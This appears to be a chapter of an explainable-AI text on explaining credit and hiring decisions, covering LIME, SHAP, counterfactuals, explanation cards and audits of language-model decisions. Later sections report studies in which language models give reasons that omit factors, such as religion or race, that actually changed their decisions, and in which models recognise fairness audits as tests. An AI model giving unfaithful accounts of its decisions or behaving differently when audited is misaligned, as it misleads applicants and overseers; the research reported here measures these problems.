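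Two correct explanations can disagree on these measures. As long as Ana's savings stay below 5, a narrow LIME fit matches the model exactly, with coefficients of 1 for income, 2 for savings and −20 for the missed payment. SHAP with Bo as the reference gives −10, −19.5 and −12.5 for the same features. The top two features are the same in both lists, so agreement on features is 100%. Their order is reversed, so agreement on rank is zero, and only the missed payment has the same sign in both lists. Both lists are right about savings. LIME's +2 means more savings would help Ana, and SHAP's −19.5 means she lost points by having less than Bo.

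Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tabular data, news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some people. On the texts, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on the photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

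Later work has measured explanation methods against a known answer, which is more useful than measuring them against each other. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested them on a glass-box model, whose exact feature importances can be read directly. It compared each method's ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Kernel SHAP improved from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of sample count, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because its coefficients describe the model's behavior near single cases and the test measured global importance.

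Even two versions of SHAP can give different explanations. In an example with 50 Taiwanese credit card customers, the textbook chapter compares Kernel SHAP with a faster version for decision trees. The two versions shared four of their top five features on average, and three at worst.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. This could help if it makes the model simpler. But if the developer has trained the model to produce agreement, that agreement is weaker evidence that the methods are right.

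Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally good models rely on the same two features but rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The bank can avoid this problem when it explains Ana's refusal, because that explanation needs to be faithful only to the model the bank used, but it would face the problem if it claimed that savings matter more than income for repayment in general.

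### Testing predictions with fresh queries

The most direct check is to work out what the explanation implies about an input that nobody has tried, and then query the model.

| Explanation of Ana's refusal | Prediction | Fresh query | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: 9.5 points per thousand euros of savings | A rise of 4.75 points | Savings of 4.5 | 19, a rise of 1 |
| SHAP with Bo: −12.5 for the missed payment | A score of 30.5 without it | No missed payment | 38 |
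| Anchor: missed payment and savings below 5 | Refusal at any income | Income of 55 | 43, approval |
| Counterfactual: savings of 7.5 | Approval | Savings of 7.5 | 40, approval |

Only the counterfactual passes the test. SHAP's Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of removing one feature, but Ana may well read them that way, so the test shows that they are unsuitable for this use.

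Yeh and colleagues turned the idea into a score in 2019:

infidelity = average over random changes of [predicted change − actual change]²

For the six applications that mix Ana's values with Bo's, SHAP's shares predict two scores exactly and miss four by 7.5 points. The infidelity is 4 × 7.5² / 6 = 37.5, or a typical error of about 6 points. This calculation only works if the units match. The textbook chapter sets a target below 0.01 for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but its example returns about 73 million. That number doesn't measure SHAP's faithfulness, because the code multiplies SHAP's shares by the raw size of customers' bills, when each share is already the feature's whole contribution.

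The queries also have to be new. LIME fits its line to one set of copies, so testing it on the same copies would make the line look more accurate than it is. The new queries should describe possible applicants, preferably ones close to Ana or to the pass mark.

Remove-and-retrain is a test that takes more computation. The tester deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The result shows which features carry information about repayment, but those may not be the features that lowered Ana's score.

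### Attributions that do no better than guessing

An attribution can be exact and perfectly repeatable and still fail to predict how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness, called efficiency for Shapley values, means that the features' shares add up to the whole difference between the model's output and the reference output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's share depends only on its own function.

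Their theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that part of the reference group lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes a rich class of possible models, which can behave in any given way near the person and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Suppose someone uses the share of savings to decide whether the score rises or falls as savings increase. Then

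P(correct if it rises) + P(correct if it falls) ≤ 1

where each probability is the worst case over all the models that might be in use. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

Shares depend on the reference group, which may be far from the person. Suppose two lenders use only savings, and both give Ana 18 points and Bo 60. With Bo as the reference, completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between their scores, so savings gets −42 at both lenders. At one lender, the score rises steadily between Ana's savings and Bo's. At the other, it dips just above Ana's 4 thousand before it climbs, so saving a little more would lower her score. Ana can't tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with.

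Shares often have a misleading sign, even for very simple formulas. Suppose a model has one feature and the output x² − x, and 30% of the reference group have x = −1, 40% have 0 and 30% have 1. The average output is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 0, so the feature's share is −0.6, yet raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 0.11. If the model is ax² − x and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the share has the wrong sign for about 30% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is between a quarter and a half for a family of such formulas that includes higher powers of x.

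They also ran tests on eight real datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and chose 20 cases, then moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions to see how the network's output actually changed. SHAP came close to random guessing, both at finding the direction that would raise an output and at detecting whether a feature mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients (the slopes of the model's output) could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images.

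The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which lacks completeness. It also doesn't apply to linear models or to features with only a few values, such as whether a payment was missed. Knowing how the bank trained its model might also rule out the problem cases, although ordinary training did not rule them out in the experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To learn whether saving a little more helps Ana, the bank can run the model with her savings set to 4.5 and then 5, without calculating any shares.

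### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a revision of a 2025 paper, ask for much less. They require only that an explanation tell its recipient something about the model's other outputs. What it can tell her depends on what she already knows. Let F be the set of all models that the bank might be using, as far as Ana knows. Then

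F_predict = the models in F that give Ana 18 points

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which her explanation is also correct

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other applicants, F_predict allows a pattern of outputs that F_explain does not. Otherwise, the explanation excludes nothing that Ana could observe in a sample.

Suppose Ana knows that her score is a straight-line function of her savings, and the bank tells her that the slope at her savings is 2. The explanation is informative, because she can use it with her score to work out the whole model, 10 + 2 × savings. Now suppose she knows only that the score stays within 0.1 points of some straight line. The score could have a tiny wiggle at her savings of 4, so the slope there could be anything, whether the line is steep or flat. The bank's statement about the slope is still true, but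 she can't learn anything from it about any other applicant.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the common methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
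| Slope of the output | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and can't change too fast |

The proofs for the middle column use the same idea. A sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the explanation in a tiny part of the input space and give any outputs for the people in the sample. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. New queries have a similar limit, because without some knowledge of the model they establish only the outputs for the inputs tested.

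There are two exceptions. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is always informative, because everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. A counterfactual that is provably the closest is also always informative, because it implies that the bank would refuse every application closer to Ana's own. But it doesn't tell her how far she can depart from the recommended change and still be approved, and most search algorithms don't prove that the counterfactual they find is the closest.

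An explanation can be informative in the theorems' sense without being useful. A tree with a known maximum depth of 20 counts as simple enough, although it can have more than a million end points. An explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only one pattern in a very small region. But the definition also requires certainty. Ana may reasonably think it unlikely that a lender's model approves savings of 7.5 and refuses 7.6, but the framework doesn't count such probable conclusions. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information a person needs for a given purpose, and they consider only tabular data.

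### Explanation Cards

If an explanation is informative only when the recipient knows something about the model, the bank can supply that knowledge with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a short card that states which conclusions the recipient may draw. For counterfactuals, the card covers three things people tend to assume. In the definitions, f is the model, t the pass mark, x₀ the person's application and x_C the counterfactual.

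- Monotonicity: going further than the advice does no harm. A set of approved applications that contains x_C is monotone in a feature if increasing that feature by any amount, for any application in the set, still leads to approval.
- Stability of the counterfactual: small changes in other features do no harm. There is a range for each feature, with x_C strictly inside, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x within all the ranges.
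- Stability around the input: similar people can follow the same advice. There is a range for each feature, with x₀ strictly inside, such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for every x within all the ranges.

Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it may hold only along a single line through the counterfactual, and a randomly chosen applicant almost never lies on that line.

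One example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, the system refused an applicant's loan because of missing savings, and the applicant should open a savings account with 100 German marks. The advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, would get the same refusal and advice.

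These additions would help the applicant complain as well as plan. The applicant learns that the tree may penalise opening a checking account and that it probably uses age. A second card, for a tree that predicts income from US census data, recommends a master's degree, with a warning that the advice holds only if the person's education stops there.

To produce such a card for a decision tree, the decision maker searches for a counterfactual and follows the tree's branches to the end point that the counterfactual reaches. The conditions along the way, such as "savings above 100", define the ranges within which approval is certain. To find the stable ranges around the input, the decision maker shifts the counterfactual's ranges back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the ranges of the applicant's own end point. Software can insert these numbers into a standard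 text.

The bank could do the same with its formula, but it would have to change its advice. With savings of 7.5, Ana scores exactly 40, so the counterfactual is not stable, because any fall in her income would get her refused again. With savings of 8.5, she would score 42. The bank could then promise on her card to approve her as long as her income stays above 29 and her savings above 8. It could add that it refuses everyone with a missed payment, an income between 29 and 50, and savings between 3.5 and 5, and that 4.5 more in savings would get any of them approved.

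For SHAP, the card plots a feature's shares for the 50 people in the data most similar to the case, along with the smallest and largest changes in the model's output when that feature varies. If the gap between the two is wide, the reader should not use the shares to predict anything. In one heart disease example, the shares rose with age among similar patients, but the patient's own predicted risk would have fallen with age.

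The proposal's weakness is that its counterfactual cards describe decision trees, whose ranges are easy to read off. A lender with a large neural network would need a solver to prove that approval holds throughout a range, and solvers struggle with large models. Testing random points within the range is easier but doesn't prove that approval holds at the points in between. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real applicants. Still, a bank that can't find a stable range of useful size has learned that its advice is fragile, and should say so if it sends that advice.

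### Using an interpretable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow. According to the textbook chapter's summary of her argument as it applies to credit scoring, explanations of black boxes are unstable and contradict one another, interpretable models are about as accurate on most tabular data, and a wrong explanation of an important decision does more harm than a small loss of accuracy.

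The evidence on stability supports her. If the bank publishes its formula, Ana can see that her 18 points are 30 + 8 − 20. This breakdown needs no reference group or sampling, and it's the same every time. The informativeness theorems also support her. If the bank has to show that its model is simple before its explanations mean anything, it might as well use a model that people can read.

Accuracy is more disputed. The chapter estimates that interpretable credit models typically lose 1 to 3 points of AUC compared with a well-tuned black box. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, so an interpretable model typically misranks one to three more of every hundred such pairs. The chapter offers no supporting experiment for this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that accuracy hardly suffers. The heart-screening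 audit attributes differences in reported accuracy to target leakage rather than model type. Leakage means that the inputs already contain traces of the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. That result comes from medicine, but lenders can make the same mistake, so a bank should rule out leakage before it concludes that a black box predicts better.

A small loss of accuracy can still matter to a lender with a million customers, and to the people whom a less accurate model would wrongly refuse. Even a model in a readable form can be too large for people to follow, since a decision tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 end points. A short formula does not help Ana if the bank keeps it secret. A published formula would at least show her the higher penalty for people with low savings, which most of the attributions above would not, but it would not justify that penalty.

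The chapter suggests interpretable models for high-stakes products with few customers, such as small-business loans, and black boxes for consumer credit, where volumes are large and decisions are quick. This division reflects the lender's costs more than the applicant's interests, because a refusal is just as serious for Ana when the bank has many other customers. It would be fairer to make the bank compare both kinds of model on its own data, and to accept a black box only if it makes clearly fewer mistakes and its explanations pass the tests above.

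## Explaining decisions made by language models

A bank could replace its formula with a large language model that reads Ana's application form, her bank statements and a letter in which she explains the missed payment, and answers "approve" or "refuse". Employers can screen CVs in the same way. The bank can no longer list the model's features, because any phrase in the file might affect the answer. The model can also give different answers for the same file. But the bank can ask the model for its reasons, which it can't do with a formula.

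### Answers that vary between runs

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much models' answers vary when the same request is repeated. The 70 requests asked whether documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Suzuki sent each request five times a day on two days to 14 commercial services, using the least random settings each service accepted. At least one verdict changed in 12 of the 14 services. Within a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service, and GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 through OpenAI's. The passages the models quoted as evidence changed about twice as often, on 23 and 11 requests respectively.

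Suzuki ran an openly available model 700 times on their employer's hardware and got identical output every time. Suzuki was also testing a system built at that company. Getting identical output required software that stops other requests on the same machine from affecting the result. A bank that rents a model from a provider can't install such software itself.

A language model can have similar overall accuracy in two runs but make different decisions on individual cases. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same 1,131 research records performed about equally well overall but disagreed on 94 of them.

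Anyone who edits a file to see whether the answer changes therefore has to query both versions several times. If the model approves a file with probability p, two runs on that same file disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

If the model approves Ana's file 20% of the time, two runs will disagree 32% of the time. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it would therefore show a change that often, even if the edit had no effect.

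### Removing and rewriting passages

Changing the input and recording the output works for text much as it does for tables. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes the usual steps, which are to leave out or replace some words in a prompt, send each altered version to the model, and measure how much the output differs from the original. For a yes/no decision, the analyst can compare the share of approvals over repeated runs.

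The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that removing single words misses how words work together. If Ana's letter and bank statement both mention the missed payment, deleting either mention may change nothing, because the model can still read the other. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the missed payment doesn't matter.

Long files contain too many words to test one by one, so *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with large blocks of text and moves on to smaller units. It also adapts LIME and SHAP to models that write text instead of choosing a label, by converting each output into a number.

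Rewriting a passage can reveal causes that deletion would miss. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model investigates another by editing its prompts and collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation consists of 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars, so a bank could afford to run one when an applicant disputes a refusal.

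### What counts as a small change to a text

A counterfactual should change as little as possible, but texts have no obvious unit of distance. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use two measures. One counts edits:

closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

The other converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. The example below, which counts edits in words, shows why counting edits alone is not enough. Ana's letter might say "I have never missed a payment".

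| Rewritten sentence | Edits | Closeness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have missed a payment | 1 | 0.83 | Opposite |
| All my payments were on time | 6 | 0 | Much the same |

Counting the facts that change is often more useful for explaining a decision. If a program writes the case descriptions from a table, the analyst can count the entries that differ between two cases, a number called the Hamming distance. Changing one fact can still produce a description of an impossible person. When researchers changed only the age in a description of a breast cancer patient, they got a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

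An edit can also change more than the analyst intends. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. The models' average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But besides names, titles and pronouns, the versions differed in descriptive wording, with terms such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording. When playing an ordinary recruiter, three of four models still gave higher estimates to CVs with a male name, title and pronouns. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the wording explained the rest.

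### Audits that change one attribute

Auditors use pairs of nearly identical files to test whether a model treats groups differently. For a yes/no decision, only the pairs with two different answers matter:

gap = (pairs with a yes only for version A − pairs with a yes only for version B) / all pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of white or Black Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points.

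In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started from real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. They made 8,373 pairs of applications with the same income, debt and loan. One application in each pair had data from a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other had data from a mostly white neighbourhood. Four small open models then decided each application and chose their reasons from a standard list of nine.

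Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with data from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with data from white ones. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions almost equally often, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations. An auditor who looked only at its decisions would have missed these extra reasons, which would have given the applicant more problems to fix before reapplying.

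Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. The neighbourhoods in a pair differed slightly in relative income, so the pairs do not isolate ethnicity perfectly.

Larger and newer models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). This audit sent five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first out of four applicants improved a person's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

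In the audit, the models always ranked four applications equally when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison by including applications of different quality. For lending, these hidden rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid.

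The two lending audits are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues tested much smaller models and stated each neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a far stronger signal than a name. A bank therefore has to audit the model it uses, on the data in its own files.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

A language model can write a fluent explanation of any decision that may still leave out what mattered. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, added a sentence about religion to loan applications and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the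 other.

One way to test such explanations is to see whether they help someone predict the model's other decisions:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a similar case that differs in one or two facts.
3. Show a reader the original case, the model's answer and the changed case, and ask what the model will answer for the changed case.
4. Ask again, this time also showing the explanation.
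5. Query the model on the changed case and check both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls it counterfactual simulation when a reader uses a model's explanation to predict its answer to a changed version of the case. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer to the original case. This is a weaker test because the explanation may reveal that answer.

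Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the result into a score, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they didn't help. A negative score means they misled the readers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the score is 9.55/27.5, or about 0.35, which means the explanations removed about a third of the errors.

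### Explanations that improve prediction

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven tasks. In six, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit. In the seventh, they chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Each task used 1,000 pairs of cases. In the six prediction tasks, both cases in a pair came from existing datasets and differed in at most two facts, which avoided most impossible combinations of facts about a person. Five other language model set-ups, some from the same families, acted as readers.

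Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations that the researchers call highly misleading because all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
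| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Scores depended more on the task than on model size, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car, where several smaller models scored below zero.

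Some of the gain depends on the readers. Without explanations, they predicted far too often that the answer would change, and the explanations partly corrected this. The reader Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% with explanations. Better readers benefited less. The explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 11.9.

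Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation contains anything that another model could not have written. They replaced it with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still achieved 88% to 95% of the original scores, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could supply.

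### Explanations that leave out the cause

One of the misleading explanations concerned income. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked full-time as an executive manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the most important factor and discussed her age, her education and the gender pay gap, but did not mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with otherwise identical details, the model predicted an income below $50,000. All five readers had expected the same prediction for both women because the occupation was the same.

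This pair can't show whether race or marital status made the difference, because both changed. Each model also answered each case only once, so the difference might be random. An investigator would need to change race and marital status separately and repeat every query.

In the car task, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue straight, killing four men in the car, rather than swerve and kill four women on the crossing. Both explanations cited a preference for not swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve.

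Across the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, but changes in education and occupation did raise the risk. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias. However, an average can't rule out bias in a particular decision. A lender whose explanations misled 7% of the time would also send 700 misleading letters for every 10,000 refusals.

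### Why other studies found explanations unreliable

Asking models to write their own counterfactuals produced a less favourable result. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what would have to change for them to give a different answer. The cases had only two to four features, so the researchers could query every combination and find the closest real counterfactual.

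When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked but changed far too much. To get a house valued at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. A bank that relied on such answers might tell Ana to save 50 thousand, which is far more than she needs, or 4.5 thousand, which would get her refused again.

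Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were better at editing film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own answers. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but also less likely to change the answer, and so less faithful as explanations.

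These results are compatible with the positive ones because writing a counterfactual is harder than giving a useful reason. If a model correctly explains that low savings counted against Ana, a reader can predict that it would approve her with savings of 50 thousand, but can't tell whether 7.5 thousand would be enough. Knowing which facts matter and in which direction helps on the test by Mayne and colleagues, while a counterfactual has to locate the exact point at which the answer changes.

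The accuracy of an explanation probably also depends on the kind of behaviour being explained. In a medical or income prediction, the important facts are fairly obvious, so a sensible explanation will often be right. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising responses in real conversations, such as the error with the parameter names. They gave a second language model three tools that describe the internal state of the model under study. None of the tools helped it predict the effect of an edit better than the conversation alone did. Training models to explain their own surprising responses gave mixed results. Surprising causes, which people are least able to guess, therefore seem hard to explain by any method.

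The religion study also had a different aim. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors that models use without mentioning them, whereas the positive study measured how useful explanations were on average. An explanation that correctly cites income and debt can improve most predictions and still omit religion.

A bank can therefore use a model's explanation as a list of claims to test, but should not send it to Ana unchecked. Under American law, the bank would also have to ensure that the stated reasons were the ones that actually affected the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and Guttag, 2026) distinguishes between explanations that omit something that influenced the answer and those that cite something that did not. The paper's remedy for omissions is to delete everything the explanation does not cite from the file, then query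 the model again. In tests on two datasets, this produced more faithful explanations than asking the model to be faithful. In the income example, it would delete race and marital status, leaving identical descriptions of the two women, so any remaining difference between the answers could come only from variation between runs.

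## Presenting explanations and measuring what people learn from them

An explanation can pass every technical check and still leave Ana with a wrong idea of why the bank refused her. The tests of language models' explanations used other language models as readers, but Ana is a person who may read the bank's letter once, in a hurry. To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers have to show it to people and give them a task.

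### Choosing a task

| Outcome | Task in the loan example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Say whether the bank would approve Ana with savings of 8 | "Yes", since she would score 41 |
| Spotting errors | Read a letter that gives Ana's savings as 4 when they are really 8 | Noticing the wrong figure, without raising false alarms about correct letters |
| Deciding better | Act as a loan officer who can overrule the model | More decisions that turn out to be right |
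| Acting successfully | Choose a change, make it and apply again | Approval |
| Trust | Rate how much you trust the decision | Higher ratings for right decisions than for wrong ones |

Trust is the easiest of these to measure, because it takes only a questionnaire. But a rise in trust is an improvement only if the decision deserved more trust than it was getting. If the bank has recorded Ana's savings wrongly, a letter that increases her trust also makes her less likely to find the mistake.

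Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argues that anyone who proposes a new explanation method should name the task it is meant to improve and describe how people are expected to use it. She notes that experiments often find little benefit, and that it is then unclear whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement. With Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, she proposes calculating that room before running an experiment:

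theoretic value = best possible average score with the details of each case − best possible average score without them

Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications, and 95 of the applicants would repay. An officer who approves everyone is right 95 times, so even a perfect explanation could add only five correct decisions. The potential complementary value measures how much the explanation could add to the predictions that officers already make on their own. If both this value and the maximum possible gain are high, it is worth running an experiment that compares people who receive the explanation with people who see only the case and the model's output. The difference in their scores is the behavioural value.

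An explanation calculated from the case and the model's output adds nothing for a perfectly rational officer who knows how the data arise, because the case already contains the same information. Real officers may still benefit if the explanation helps them use details they would have missed. Ana, by contrast, doesn't know the bank's rule and couldn't work it out by thinking carefully about her own file.

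### Understanding and correctness

Tests of faithfulness are useful to applicants only if more faithful explanations lead to better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, checked this with 200 university graduates in Britain and the United States. Participants saw wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line had a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added to one stretch, and a coloured band was meant to mark that stretch. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without the band.

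The researchers set the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could control exactly how correct each explanation was. In four groups, the highlighted region overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

| Overlap | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
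|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. At an overlap of 70%, most of the benefit was gone, and reducing the overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% is unclear, because the true loss compared with a fully correct explanation could be from zero to about 15 percentage points.

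Even with a fully correct explanation, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. A person may therefore be able to use an explanation without being able to put the reason into words.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although the predictions of both groups were close to chance. Ratings were consistently related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, and even there the relationship was not strong. A bank will therefore not find out whether customers have understood its letters by asking them whether the letters are clear.

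The task was deliberately abstract so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Applicants know something about income and savings, and that knowledge might help them make sense of a partly wrong explanation, or it might make a wrong one more believable. So the percentages can't be applied to refusal letters, but the experiment shows that a high faithfulness score doesn't replace testing an explanation with readers.

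### More confidence, no better decisions

Loan officers and fraud analysts use explanations to decide whether to follow a model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from four public datasets, two of them about credit, and from a real card-fraud detection system. The versions differed only in how they filled in the features left out of a combination. Everything else on the screen stayed the same, including the model's risk score and a bar chart of the four largest shares. For comparison, participants also reviewed some cases without an explanation.

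The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| Values used for left-out features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
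| Other people's values, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values of similar people (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

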